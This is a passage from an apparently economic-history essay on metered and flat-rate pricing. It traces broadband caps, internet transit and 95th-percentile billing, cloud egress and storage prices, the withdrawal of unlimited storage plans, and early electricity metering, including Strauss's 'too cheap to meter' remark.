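Odlyzko estimated that a modem customer in 2000 downloaded about 60 megabytes a month, and a broadband customer five to ten times as much. By the end of 2024 the average American home with broadband used close to 700 gigabytes a month, according to the measurement firm OpenVault. Starting from the modem customer's 60 megabytes, usage grew nearly 50 per cent a year. Nearly all of that growth happened under flat fees, and much of it came from video that a dial-up line could not have carried.

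Data caps came in gradually. Comcast, the largest American cable company, limited its customers to 250 gigabytes a month in 2008. It later set an allowance of 1.2 terabytes in much of its territory and charged $10 for each additional 50 gigabytes. The average home used less than 60 per cent of that allowance, so the charge fell on a minority, as WorldNet's had. In June 2025 Comcast included unlimited data in its new plans, while it was losing customers to fibre companies and to home internet service from mobile companies. Customers on its older plans kept their caps unless they switched.

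American households with wired broadband now mostly pay by speed, with either no data cap or one well above average use. A 300-megabit line running day and night could download nearly 100 terabytes a month, and the average home uses less than one per cent of that. Providers can therefore share the same capacity among many homes and sell each unlimited use, as long as the homes do not all download at once.

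## Wholesale bandwidth

Internet providers and large websites pay other networks to carry their traffic to parts of the internet that their own cables do not reach. The price of this service, called transit, fell by a factor of about 15,000 between 1998 and 2026, but sellers still usually charge by measured use.

### The price of a megabit

Sellers quote transit in dollars a month for each megabit per second (Mbps) of traffic. In 1998 William Norton, a co-founder of the data-centre company Equinix, began asking network engineers what they paid. DrPeering's *Internet Transit Prices* (2010) lists the resulting American prices, which fell from $1,200 in 1998 to $675 in 2000, $75 in 2005 and $5 in 2010. On average, the price fell 37 per cent a year, halving every year and a half. The figures are rough because many contracts forbid buyers to reveal their price and quotes varied widely. About as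 many people told Norton that his numbers were too high as too low.

Long-distance capacity sometimes became more expensive. According to Odlyzko, the list price of a 1.5 Mbps private line from New York to Pittsburgh fell steeply in the 1980s, reached its low in 1992 and then rose by more than half, because companies wanted far more capacity for data than the carriers had expected.

Transit prices kept falling after 2010, but more slowly. The later rates in the table come from TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks carriers' prices. They appear in Capacity Media's *Global bandwidth pricing trends*, ISPreview's *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact* (2015), IP Carrier's *IP Transit Prices Fall 14% Annually* (2015) and Boudreau's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026).

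| Place and size of connection | Years | Yearly decline | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, small purchases (Norton) | 1998–2010 | 37% | 1.5 years |
| London, 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) | 2009–12 | 34% | 1.7 years |
| New York, 1 Gbps | 2009–12 | 28% | 2.1 years |
| London, 10 Gbps | 2011–15 | 16% | 4 years |
| Los Angeles and Miami, 10 Gbps | 2011–15 | 14% | 4.6 years |
| Hubs such as London, New York and Singapore, 100 Gbps | 2023–26 | 11–13% | 5–6 years |

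Norton had projected an American price of 63 cents for 2015, but the median in Los Angeles and Miami that year was $1.20.

By 2026 the median price of a 400 Gbps connection in the main American and European cities was 8 cents per Mbps. Compared with Norton's price for 1998, that is a decline of 29 per cent a year over 28 years, or 31 per cent after inflation, which halves the price about every two years. A buyer whose traffic stayed the same saved less, because Norton's prices are for small purchases and 400 Gbps is a very large one. *Current street prices for US Internet Transit* (Künzler, 2004) quotes a list of Norton's in which Americans paid $125 per Mbps if they committed to 1 Mbps and $30 per Mbps if they committed to 1,000 Mbps.

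Prices also differ widely between regions. In the 2004 list, an Australian buyer committed to 1,000 Mbps paid $305 per Mbps, ten times the American price. Between 2009 and 2012, a connection in São Paulo cost 5 to 8 times as much as one in New York. Networks there had to reach the United States or Europe over long undersea cables, often with few carriers to choose from. New cables and more local exchange of traffic have since cut prices, by 35 per cent a year in Mumbai and 11 per cent in São Paulo between 2023 and 2026. Prices can differ widely even within a country. DrPeering's *Ask Dr. Peering* reports that some providers in rural Texas were paying close to $50 per Mbps when the price in Dallas was about $2.

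### Billing by the 95th percentile

Dedicated internet connections originally had flat fees. The ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, adopted them to encourage use. According to slides on interconnection from the African Union, early commercial providers also charged for the capacity of the line, but customers with little traffic did not want to pay for a mostly idle line. Some providers tried charging for average use, which an occasional burst of traffic could distort. One provider then decided to ignore each customer's busiest periods when calculating bills, and the others copied it. Wholesale buyers thus moved from flat fees to metered billing, while households moved from metered billing to flat fees.

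The provider measures the average speed of the customer's traffic in every five-minute interval. A 30-day month has 8,640 of these intervals. At the end of the month the provider ranks them by speed, discards the fastest 5 per cent, which is 432 intervals or 36 hours, and bills for the highest speed that remains, known as the 95th percentile.

In a message preserved in NANOG's *What does 95th %tile mean?*, a discussion among North American network operators, Odlyzko gives the rates that UUNet, a large provider, advertised around 1999 for a 1.5 Mbps line. Customers could pay a flat $2,495 a month or choose this scale:

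| 95th percentile, in kilobits per second (kbps) | Monthly price |
|---|---|
| Up to 128 | $1,295 |
| 128–256 | $1,895 |
| 256–384 | $2,495 |
| 384–512 | $2,750 |
| Over 512 | $3,000 |

A customer whose 8,208th interval ran at 300 kbps owed $2,495, even if the line had run at full speed for a day and a half. Suppose a firm normally sends 100 kbps and copies its files to another office at full speed for an hour every night. The copies fill 360 intervals, fewer than the 432 that UUNet discards, so the firm pays $1,295. If the copies take an hour and a quarter, they fill 450 intervals. Some full-speed intervals then remain after the discard, and the bill rises to $3,000, $505 more than the flat fee.

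The metered line saved money only for customers whose 95th-percentile usage stayed below 256 kbps, a sixth of the line's capacity. Odlyzko had also heard that UUNet often gave discounts on flat-rate lines but seldom on metered ones.

Under 95th-percentile billing, the marginal price is zero most of the time, because an extra gigabyte sent at a quiet hour does not change the 95th percentile. The method therefore suits a network whose costs depend on the capacity it needs at busy times.

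Bills match costs imperfectly, because a customer's busiest hours may not be the provider's. In *Volume-based Transit Pricing*, Raja, Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a month of traffic on SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. About 16 per cent of its member networks were busy when SWITCH was busiest but ranked low on the measure that sets the bill, and the opposite was true of 15 per cent. The method of calculation also affects the bill. Most providers find the 95th percentile separately for data sent and received and bill for the higher figure, but some use the higher direction in every interval, which raised one network's bill by 20 per cent.

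### Unmetered ports and unpaid exchange

Some sellers still rent out connections, or ports, of fixed capacity without metering their use. FDCServers' *Scalable and secure IP Transit services* lists unmetered ports from $499 a month for 10 Gbps and $8,500 for 400 Gbps. Its metered 400 Gbps port costs $4,000 plus 10 cents per Mbps, so the unmetered one is cheaper for anyone who needs more than 45 Gbps, or 11 per cent of the capacity. A customer who uses the full capacity pays about 2 cents per Mbps. The seller can offer this because the port limits how much the heaviest user can send.

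Two networks can also connect directly to exchange traffic, an arrangement called peering, and usually neither pays the other. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, found that the large cloud companies all have some unpaid peering in Britain. Cloudflare, which delivers content for websites, has unpaid peering with more than 12,000 networks, according to the CMA's *Analysis of cloud providers' cost of egress*. Each side still pays for its equipment and often for a port at an exchange point, a building where many networks meet, but those costs do not rise with traffic until the port is full.

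Whether peering is worthwhile depends on the price of the transit it replaces. In 2010 Norton estimated that a 10 Gbps connection at a public exchange cost $10,000 a month. With transit at $5 per Mbps, peering paid off for a network that could move at least 2,000 Mbps onto the connection, which could carry about 7,600. At the 94 cents per Mbps that Norton projected for 2014, the network would have had to move 10,638 Mbps, more than the connection could carry.

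Norton concluded that cheap transit would drive public exchanges out of business, but Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever (2025) found 1,065 exchanges in a worldwide registry. Norton was probably wrong because the projection assumed peering would keep costing $10,000 while the price of transit collapsed.

### Sending data out of the cloud

Companies that rent servers from cloud providers pay an egress fee for each gigabyte (GB) of data they send out to the internet. In February 2010, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cut its price for the first 10,000 GB a month from 17 to 15 cents per GB (Barr, *AWS Outbound Data Transfer Prices Reduced By $0.02/GB*, 2010). A further 25 per cent cut in December 2014 brought it to 9 cents (Barr, *AWS Data Transfer Price Reduction*, 2014), and it was still 9 cents in June 2026 (Security Boulevard, *AWS Data Transfer Costs*, 2026). Since the 2010 cut, the price before inflation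 has fallen by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it in about 22 years. After inflation, it has fallen by between 5 and 6 per cent a year.

Comparing egress fees with transit requires converting Mbps to GB. One Mbps sustained for 30 days carries 324 GB, but transit is billed at the 95th percentile of traffic, which Raja and colleagues found was two to three times the average for networks that mostly send data. Each billed Mbps therefore carries roughly 108 to 162 GB. The table applies this conversion to all three years. Its egress price for 2000 is the rate that, according to Odlyzko, web-hosting companies charged for traffic beyond the customer's allowance.

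| Year | Transit, per Mbps per month | Transit, per GB | Egress price, per GB | Egress price as a multiple of transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $675 | $4–6 | $30–50 (web hosting) | 5–12 |
| 2010 | $5 | 3–5 cents | 15 cents (AWS) | 3–5 |
| 2026 | 8 cents | 0.05–0.07 cents | 9 cents (AWS) | 120–180 |

The 2026 multiple compares a small customer's list price with the rate for a very large port. Cloudflare's *What is AWS data transfer pricing?* gives AWS's lowest list price as 5 cents per GB, for usage beyond 150,000 GB a month. That is still about 70 to 100 times the price of transit, though larger customers negotiate discounts.

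AWS told the CMA that its fees reflect the cost of building and running a global network, of which transit is only a part. But the CMA found that both AWS's list prices and its average revenue per GB were well above its unit costs. It also noted that cloud companies don't charge for incoming data, which uses much of the same equipment. One cloud provider said that extra outgoing traffic cost it nothing within the capacity it had already committed to buy. Google Cloud argued that egress prices were trending down and that egress made up a tiny share of customers' spending, but the CMA's *Egress fees* found that the list prices of AWS, Microsoft and Google were largely unchanged over five years.

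A network in a major city can choose between many transit sellers, but a company that stores its data with one cloud provider has to pay that provider egress fees to get the data out. Oracle, a smaller rival, told the CMA that some providers use these fees to lock customers in. In March 2026 AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch to another provider, and to lower them for customers who move data between several clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

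### Why professional buyers accept a meter

Professionals may tolerate metering better when they can work out how to keep the bill down, as large networks do by, for example, moving traffic from transit to peering. But Odlyzko noticed that many of the engineers in the 2001 discussion, who apparently paid 95th-percentile bills themselves, had never found out how their providers calculated them. Most just paid because they had more valuable things to do.

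A more important difference is that the people who use a wholesale connection do not see the bill, whereas a household that pays by the minute is reminded of the price whenever someone goes online. SWITCH recovered two-thirds of its costs by charging Swiss universities for traffic, but the universities did not pass the charges on to departments or individuals. SWITCH's traffic at least doubled every year through the 1990s. In Britain, the academic network JANET began charging universities about 3 cents per megabyte for traffic from the United States in the autumn of 1998, except between 1 and 6 in the morning. That traffic kept doubling every year, and the share arriving in the free hours barely changed.

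Administrators at some Swiss universities responded to the charges by storing copies of popular web pages or blocking direct connections to reduce traffic. But some of this reduction was on lines with spare capacity, and some of the measures made the service more expensive for everyone by adding to the load on servers.

Internet providers can also absorb a metered cost because they spread it over many customers. If a provider bought transit for all the traffic of an average American home, about 700 GB a month, it would pay roughly 55 to 70 cents at the 2026 price. This assumes that the 95th percentile of traffic is 3.25 to 4 times the average, as Raja and colleagues found for networks that mostly receive data. In 2000, a modem user's 60 megabytes a month would have cost about 40 to 50 cents. The price of transit fell almost as fast as households' use grew, so providers could keep paying for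 metered transit while charging customers a flat fee. Some companies that build on AI models similarly pay per token and charge a monthly fee.

For many cloud customers, egress fees are too small to matter. In the CMA's *Customer views on egress fees*, one customer said they had never exceeded 0.5 per cent of its monthly bill. ITPro's *CMA review reveals conflicting views on UK cloud competition* reports that others called them a "necessary evil" or a "cost of doing business". Customers who regularly copied large databases between clouds objected more strongly, and one said it was paying ten times what a single move to another provider would have cost.

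Businesses have also rejected metered pricing outright. In 1998 the telephone company Sprint announced a service that combined a firm's voice, video and data on one network and charged by the volume of data. Customers protested so strongly that Sprint quickly withdrew the proposal.

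## Data storage

Most people pay nothing extra to save one more file, because they own a disk with room on it or use an online service with free space. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Dropbox offered unlimited online storage but withdrew those offers between 2015 and 2023. Businesses that rent storage from Amazon have paid by the gigabyte since 2006.

### The price of a gigabyte

IBM's first disk drive, the RAMAC of 1956, held about 5 megabytes and cost roughly $10,000 for each of them, according to GetUSB.info's *How Much Memory Prices Have Dropped*, a vendor's blog post. That is $10 million a gigabyte. By 2022 the price was about 1.4 cents, according to Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, which draws on the purchases of an American company that backs up customers' computers online. The two prices imply an average fall of 27 per cent a year, which halves the price every two and a quarter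 years, but the rate varied a great deal:

| Period | Price per gigabyte | Yearly decline | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–81 | $10 million to $1 million | 9% | 7.5 years |
| 1981–2009 | $1 million to 11 cents | 44% | 1.2 years |
| 2009–11 | 11 cents to 6 cents | 26% | 2.3 years |
| 2011–15 | 6 cents to 3.8 cents | 11% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–17 | 3.8 cents to 2.8 cents | 14% | 4.5 years |
| 2017–22 | 2.8 cents to 1.4 cents | 11% | 5.8 years |

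The 1981 price comes from a collection by Matthew Komorowski that Backblaze cites, and the later prices are what Backblaze paid for its own drives. Adjusting for inflation would add one to four percentage points to each yearly rate.

The first row is the least certain because it combines one price from each of two sources. Computerworld's *Data storage goes from $1M to 2 cents per gigabyte* gives an average decline of 41 per cent a year since 1956, which does not fit the RAMAC price. At that rate, a gigabyte that cost $10 million in 1956 would have cost 2 cents by 1994, but Backblaze was still paying 11 cents in 2009.

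The best-known long series, by John McCallum, also appears to show a steep early decline. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* uses a chart based mostly on McCallum's data, in which the price falls by a factor of ten trillion between 1955 and 2015, or about 39 per cent a year. The chart covers several kinds of storage, and its oldest points must describe something much more expensive than a disk. McCallum's lowest disk price in 2015 was about 3 cents a gigabyte, and ten trillion times that is $300 billion a gigabyte, or 30,000 times the RAMAC's price.

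The sources agree more about the slowdown. AI Impacts found little decline between 2011 and 2015. Backblaze dates the break to October 2011, when floods in Thailand disrupted the supply of drives, though its own costs had already been falling more slowly than the long-run trend. Prices recovered from the floods but did not return to their old rate of decline. In its 2017 review, Backblaze wondered whether buyers had decided that 4-terabyte (4,000-gigabyte) drives were big enough, leaving too little demand to make larger ones cheap. It later forecast a price of 1 cent a gigabyte by mid-2025 (Blocks & Files, *Backblaze predicts HDD prices will fall to 1¢/GB by mid-2025*).

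### The shortage of 2026

Hard disk contract prices then rose for five quarters in a row to June 2026, because manufacturers were supplying AI data centres first, according to *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (TechNews, 2026). In August Seagate, one of the largest manufacturers, was sending 90 per cent of its capacity to business customers, some of whom were trying to reserve drives for 2029 (Udinmwen, *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres*, 2026). The external drives that households buy more than doubled in price in under a year (Brosdahl, *External Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled in Under a Year*, 2026).

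Problems with the helium supply, as well as demand from AI, raised hard drive prices. High-capacity drives contain helium, which lets manufacturers fit more platters into each one, and Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium. Iranian missiles struck Qatar's main industrial site for gas in March 2026, according to *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* (Loynds, 2026).

Memory chip prices rose even faster. The market-research firm TrendForce (2026) expected first-quarter contract prices to rise 90 to 95 per cent for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 55 to 60 per cent for NAND flash, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. For the second quarter, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast further rises of 58 to 63 per cent for DRAM and 70 to 75 per cent for NAND. If both forecasts were right, the price of DRAM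 tripled in six months and the price of NAND rose more than 2.6-fold.

A doubling of disk prices would have undone about 15 months of decline when prices were falling 44 per cent a year, but at the 2017–22 rate it undoes nearly six years.

### Space to spare

People can avoid paying for each unit of storage by buying a disk. Personal computers came with their own disks, so this change took the same 16 years as it did for computer time. The marginal price of saving a file is zero except when the disk is full and the owner has to buy another.

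The other way is for somebody else to pay, as advertisers did for Gmail. Google launched the email service in 2004 with 1 gigabyte of free storage, when rival free services typically gave a few megabytes. In 2006 Amazon was charging businesses 15 cents a month to store a gigabyte. At that price, a full 1-gigabyte Gmail account would have cost $1.80 a year to store, and most accounts held much less.

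Gmail limited each user to a gigabyte of storage, but that was enough that ordinary users paid nothing extra for another message. It launched 39 years after the first commercial time-sharing services, which charged for storage by the character. Unlimited storage reached a mass market about ten years after Gmail.

### Four unlimited offers

| Service | Unlimited offer | Began | Ended | Replacement |
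|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft OneDrive | Included with an Office 365 subscription | October 2014 | November 2015 | 1 TB |
| Amazon Cloud Drive | $59.99 a year | March 2015 | June 2017 | $59.99 a year for each TB |
| Google Photos | Free, for photos and videos up to a set quality | May 2015 | June 2021 | 15 GB free, shared with Gmail and Google Drive |
| Dropbox Advanced | As much space as a business team needed | 2017 | August 2023 | 15 TB for three users, plus 5 TB for each additional user |

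Microsoft's offer of unlimited storage was the shortest-lived. *OneDrive delivers unlimited cloud storage to Office 365 subscribers* (Jones, 2014) announced that storage limits had become "a thing of the past". A year later Microsoft ended the offer, blaming a small number of customers who had backed up several computers and stored whole film collections. Some had stored more than 75 TB, or 14,000 times the average, according to the announcement quoted in *Microsoft Reduces OneDrive Storage for Office 365 and Free Users* (MacRumors, 2015).

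AnandTech's *Microsoft Slashes OneDrive Storage Allotments* notes that Microsoft's figures put the average user's storage at about 5 gigabytes. At the price Backblaze paid for disks in early 2015, storing one copy of 75 TB took $2,850 of disk, or about 41 years of a $70 annual subscription. One copy of the average user's files took 20 cents of disk. If Microsoft's average covered all its users, it included the heavy ones, so they did not make the service expensive to provide overall.

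Microsoft also cut the free allowance by two-thirds (CIO's *OneDrive dumps unlimited storage, slashes free storage amount by two-thirds*, 2015). AnandTech objected that abuse of a paid plan was no reason to shrink the free one, which suggests that Microsoft also wanted to save money on ordinary users. Customers who had stored more than 1 TB could keep the extra space for a year, after which their files would become read-only and Microsoft might eventually delete them (Technology Decisions' *Microsoft slashes OneDrive storage allocations*). A post titled "Give us our storage back" on Microsoft's feedback site drew more than 4,200 comments (Fortune's *Microsoft tries to fix free storage snafu*, 2015).

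Amazon (2015) promoted its unlimited plan by saying that most people do not know how many gigabytes they need. In August 2016 it extended the plan to Britain for £55 a year. In June 2017 it announced the end of the plan, saying it was "providing options for customers to choose the storage plan that is right for them" (BetaNews, *Amazon kills off unlimited cloud storage option for Amazon Drive*, 2017), and gave no figures on heavy users. At the price Amazon then charged businesses, storing 1 TB for a year cost $276. Members of Amazon's Prime programme kept unlimited storage for photos.

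In November 2020, Google (2020) gave a different reason, saying that it had to keep pace with growing demand, with people uploading 28 billion photos and videos a week. At that rate, the 4 trillion items the service held would have taken less than three years to upload. The service was five and a half years old, so the upload rate must have risen. Google did not mention heavy users, and its limits on quality had already reduced the space a single file could take up.

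Google did not count existing uploads towards the free 15 gigabytes, which it expected to last over 80 per cent of users roughly three more years. Unlike a mobile data allowance, a storage allowance does not reset every month, so a limit that affected few people in 2021 affects more each year unless they delete files or pay. Google's cheapest plan cost $1.99 a month for 100 gigabytes.

The Dropbox plan attracted customers who were not running a business. Dropbox (2023) said that some resold the space, shared it with strangers or used it to earn Chia, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for setting aside disk space. These customers often used thousands of times as much storage as genuine businesses. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers stored 35 TB or more per user, which would cost $280 a month at the price Dropbox then set for extra space.

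Dropbox also said that this behaviour had surged after other services ended similar offers. When a seller withdraws its unlimited plan, its heaviest users look for another, so the remaining sellers attract more of them. Dropbox chose not to ban particular uses because it judged that such rules would be hard to enforce.

### Amazon's metered storage

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) has charged businesses by the gigabyte since March 2006. Time-sharing firms were already renting out metered storage in 1970, at rates equivalent to $250,000 to $1 million per gigabyte a month. S3's opening price of 15 cents per gigabyte a month implies an average decline of 33 to 35 per cent a year over those 36 years.

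The price of S3 then fell unevenly. The price of a customer's first terabyte fell to 14 cents a gigabyte in November 2010 (Schwartz (2010), in *Amazon Slashes S3 Storage Pricing*) and to 12.5 cents in February 2012 (AWS (2012)). That was a decline of only 3 per cent a year, while disks were getting cheaper much faster. Competition then sped up the decline. *Updating "Cloud vs. Local Storage Costs"* (2012) reports that Amazon announced another cut for December 2012 in response to one by Google. By 2014 the price was about 3 cents. The last cut, to 2.3 cents, took effect on 1 December 2016 (AWS (2016)).

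Amazon still charged that price in March 2026, when AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026) put the total reduction at about 85 per cent. Before inflation, the price fell 9 per cent a year over the 20 years, halving roughly every seven years. After inflation, it fell about 11 per cent a year.

The next table compares S3's price with what Backblaze paid for disks. The last column shows how many days of S3 storage fees would have bought the same disk capacity.

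| Date | Disk, per GB | S3, per GB per month | Days of rent equal to the disk's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 11 cents | 15 cents | 22 |
| January 2011 | 6 cents | 14 cents | 13 |
| January 2015 | 3.8 cents | 3 cents | 38 |
| January 2017 | 2.8 cents | 2.3 cents | 37 |
| November 2022 | 1.4 cents | 2.3 cents | 18 |

The rent also covers spare copies, electricity, buildings and staff, so it should exceed the cost of a bare disk. But between 2017 and 2022 disks halved in price while the rent stayed the same, much like Amazon's fees for sending data out. Some customers pay less than the standard price, because Amazon sells cheaper storage for files they rarely open. The price of its Glacier archive, where retrieving a file usually took three to five hours, fell from 1 cent in 2012 to 0.4 cents in December 2016.

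S3 grew more than 100,000-fold despite being metered, from about 1 million gigabytes of capacity when it opened to hundreds of billions of gigabytes stored by 2026. That is growth of nearly 80 per cent a year or more. None of the four companies that offered unlimited plans published average use before and after, so we don't know how much the plans increased use. OneDrive's average was about 5 gigabytes after a year of unlimited storage, which suggests that most subscribers had little to store.

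In 2026 some sellers of metered storage began raising prices. NetApp, which sells storage equipment and subscriptions to businesses, raised its prices (Kovar, *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, 2026). Citing rising hardware costs, Cloudflare will raise the price of its standard R2 storage by 23 per cent, to 1.85 cents a gigabyte per month (Cloudflare, *Updates to R2 pricing in 2027*, 2026).

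### Why the unlimited plans ended

A stored file costs the seller money every month until somebody deletes it. A customer who uploads 10 gigabytes a month has 120 stored after a year and 600 after five, all covered by the same fee. The seller therefore relies on storage getting cheaper faster than customers' files pile up.

Let c be the seller's monthly cost per gigabyte at the start, δ the yearly rate at which it falls (in logarithmic terms), and g the gigabytes a customer adds each year. After t years the customer costs the seller, per month,

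cost = c × e^(−δt) × g × t

The monthly cost rises until t = 1/δ and then falls. Suppose c is 2 cents and the customer adds 120 gigabytes a year. At the 1981–2009 rate of decline, where δ is 0.57, the monthly cost peaks at $1.54 after 21 months. At the 2017–22 rate, where δ is about 0.12, it rises for more than eight years and peaks at $7.36. A $5 monthly fee, the price of Amazon's plan, would always cover the cost in the first case, but only for about the first three years in the second.

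The unlimited plans failed before disk prices stopped falling. All four began after the slowdown of 2011, and at least the first three ended while disks were still getting 11 to 14 per cent cheaper each year. Prices began to rise only around 2025, after all four had ended.

Extreme users are the main documented reason Dropbox ended unlimited storage, and the reason Microsoft gave for doing the same. Google cited the growth of everyone's uploads, and Amazon gave no cost reason. Disk prices were also falling more slowly, which made both extreme use and growing uploads more expensive to support. Disks to hold 75 TB cost $2,850 in early 2015. Five years later they would have cost about $160 at the old rate of decline, but about $1,600 at the newer one.

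An unlimited plan can survive heavy users if something else limits their use. Backblaze was selling unlimited backup for $5 a month when the floods raised disk prices, and it kept the plan, though it later raised the price. Its service backs up only disks attached to the customer's own computer, so a customer who wants to store 75 TB with Backblaze must first buy 75 TB of disks.

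## Electricity and water

Electricity companies first charged flat fees, as many water suppliers did, and later installed meters that most of them still use. Electricity stayed metered even though it got cheaper almost every year for most of the twentieth century. A list of services chosen because they became unmetered would leave out cases like this.

### Paying by the bulb

Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in Manhattan in September 1882 with 59 customers. According to *History of Electric Metering* (Lawton, 2025), Edison first charged a flat rate based on the number of bulbs each customer had in service. This limited how much power a customer could draw at once, but not for how long. A bulb that burned all night used several times as much coal as one that burned for an evening, and the customer paid the same for both.

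Edison's companies soon had a workable meter. The current passed through a small cell, which staff replaced each month and examined at the station. *Other Early Stations* (2013), which reproduces an early account of Edison's work, reports that 23 stations had 5,187 meters by December 1888, covering about three-quarters of their lamp capacity. Running the meters cost 22 cents a lamp per year, less than the roughly 24 cents the Manhattan station had charged for a single kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. Metering electricity was cheap almost from the start, at a time when telephone companies still had no economical way to count local calls.

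Engineers then worked out how to charge for capacity as well. A shop that uses 300 kWh a month at a steady rate needs about 0.4 kilowatts of generating capacity. A workshop that uses the same 300 kWh in 60 hours needs 5 kilowatts, 12 times as much, and most of that capacity stands idle the rest of the time. In 1892 the British engineer John Hopkinson proposed separate charges for a customer's peak demand and for the energy used, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Flat Rates Were Known in 1917 as the American Plan*. Wholesale internet providers adopted a similar method, 95th-percentile billing, about a century later.

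### Seventy years of falling prices

American households paid just under 17 cents per kWh around 1900. The price fell to its low of 2.2 cents in 1970, according to CEIC's *United States Electricity Price*, and by July 2026 it was 19.7 cents (US Inflation Calculator). The 2026 figure covers one month and comes from a different series, but the two series differ only slightly.

| Period | Price per kWh | Yearly change | Yearly change after inflation | Halving time after inflation |
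|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–32 | 17 to 5.6 cents | −3.4% | −4.9% | 14 years |
| 1932–41 | 5.6 to 3.7 cents | −4.4% | −5.2% | 13 years |
| 1941–70 | 3.7 to 2.2 cents | −1.8% | −5.0% | 13 years |
| 1970–2026 | 2.2 to 19.7 cents | +4.0% | about 0 | none |

The real price fell 36-fold over 70 years, or about 5 per cent a year, roughly as fast as the price of a telephone call from New York to Chicago fell between 1917 and 1970.

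Electricity use grew quickly even though it was metered. American electricity generation rose by about 12 per cent a year from 1901 to 1932 and by more than 8 per cent a year in the 1950s. Only 8 per cent of homes had electricity in 1907, and much of the early growth therefore came from new customers.

Prices fell largely because power stations got better at turning fuel into electricity. Edison's first station burned about 10 pounds of coal per kWh. At the average efficiency of American plants in 1970, about three-quarters of a pound of the same coal would have produced a kWh. A machine that turned all the heat into electricity would still need a quarter of a pound, and steam plants cannot come close to that, so by 1970 engineers had already made most of the savings that physics allows.

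Progress had nearly stopped by then. The average plant used 10,800 British thermal units of heat per kWh in 1960 and 10,500 in 1970. *Forward into the Past* (1992), which covers almost all American fossil-fuelled capacity from 1948 to 1987, finds that fuel efficiency and labour productivity both rose rapidly only until the late 1960s. The historian Richard Hirsh calls the halt "technological stasis" in *Fifteen Years Later Whither Restructuring in the American Electric Utility System* (Technology's Stories), and blames the behaviour of managers, engineers and manufacturers as well as hardware problems.

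According to *Average Annual Prices for Electricity Sold, 1960-2000*, the average price across all types of customer still fell from 1.69 cents in 1960 to 1.54 in 1969, or by about 3.4 per cent a year after inflation. In the 1970s, oil prices rose by an average of 26 per cent a year and coal prices by almost 16 per cent, while new environmental rules made plants more expensive to build and run. Electricity prices rose 11 per cent a year over the decade, and growth in demand slowed from about 7.5 per cent a year to just over 4.

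The real price has gone up and down since. In 2026 money, the 1970 price was about 19 cents, almost exactly what households paid in July 2026. From 2013 to 2023 the real price rose by less than 1 per cent in total, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Retail electricity prices closely tracked inflation over the last 10 years*.

### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter", a phrase that people in the AI industry have since revived. In the same passage he also expected an end to great famines, fast and safe travel under the sea and through the air, and much longer lives.

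Strauss did not say what would generate the electricity, and the only timeframe he gave was the lifetime of his listeners' children. Just before this passage, he had quoted the head of the AEC's reactor programme, who expected industrial atomic power in 5 to 15 years.

In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear trade group, argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. A biographer, former AEC staff and Strauss's son supported this account. The AEC's fusion programme was still secret in 1954, so Strauss could not have mentioned it. The group also said that Strauss knew nuclear power would not be profitable for some years.

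Thomas Wellock's *“Too Cheap to Meter”*, a history of the phrase, rejects the reading that Strauss meant fusion. Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned reactors and other current AEC business, and the speech discussed fission at length. When Strauss disclosed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

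The best evidence comes from a radio interview a few days after the speech, when reporters asked Strauss about the quotation and about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors). He replied that his children and grandchildren would have power too cheap to meter, "just as we have water today that's too cheap to be metered". He said the day might be close and that he hoped to live to see it. He died in 1974, when electricity prices were rising steeply.

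Strauss said in the speech that a government body ought not to make predictions and that he was making his as a private person. The AEC itself had told Congress a few months earlier that reactors might come down to about the cost of conventional plants. The power industry disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The magazine Electrical World called it a delusion that would make bills harder to explain, and said that utilities would welcome many more customers, "with a meter in each and every one".

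The first large American nuclear plant for commercial power, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. Its electricity would cost up to 6.5 cents per kWh, according to TIME's *Atomic Energy*, compared with 0.4 cents from coal plants in the Ohio Valley and a national average of 0.7 to 0.8 cents. The local utility planned to use it only at peak times. Around the same time, Argonne National Laboratory cut the estimated cost of power from an experimental reactor from 5.2 to 3.2 cents, which TIME still considered too high for commercial use.

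Shippingport was expensive partly because its builders tested several versions of the same equipment and worked slowly for safety. Even so, its construction cost shows why cheap fuel was not enough to make electricity cheap. The plant cost $110 million and initially produced as little as 60,000 kilowatts. If interest and depreciation came to 10 per cent a year, the owners had to recover $11 million annually. Running at that output all year, the plant would have produced about 526 million kWh, so each kWh would have had to earn 2.1 cents before fuel and staff, which is five times the full price of Ohio Valley coal power.

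Construction costs for later nuclear plants rose from about $150 per kilowatt of capacity in 1971 to more than $1,200 in the early 1980s. That was an eightfold increase, while consumer prices rose by a factor of less than two and a half. American utilities cancelled 63 reactors between 1975 and 1980, and after 1978 they ordered no more for decades. Electricity from a new plant built at the cost of recent American and western European projects would cost about 14 cents per kWh over the plant's lifetime, excluding delivery to homes.

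### Why electricity kept its meters

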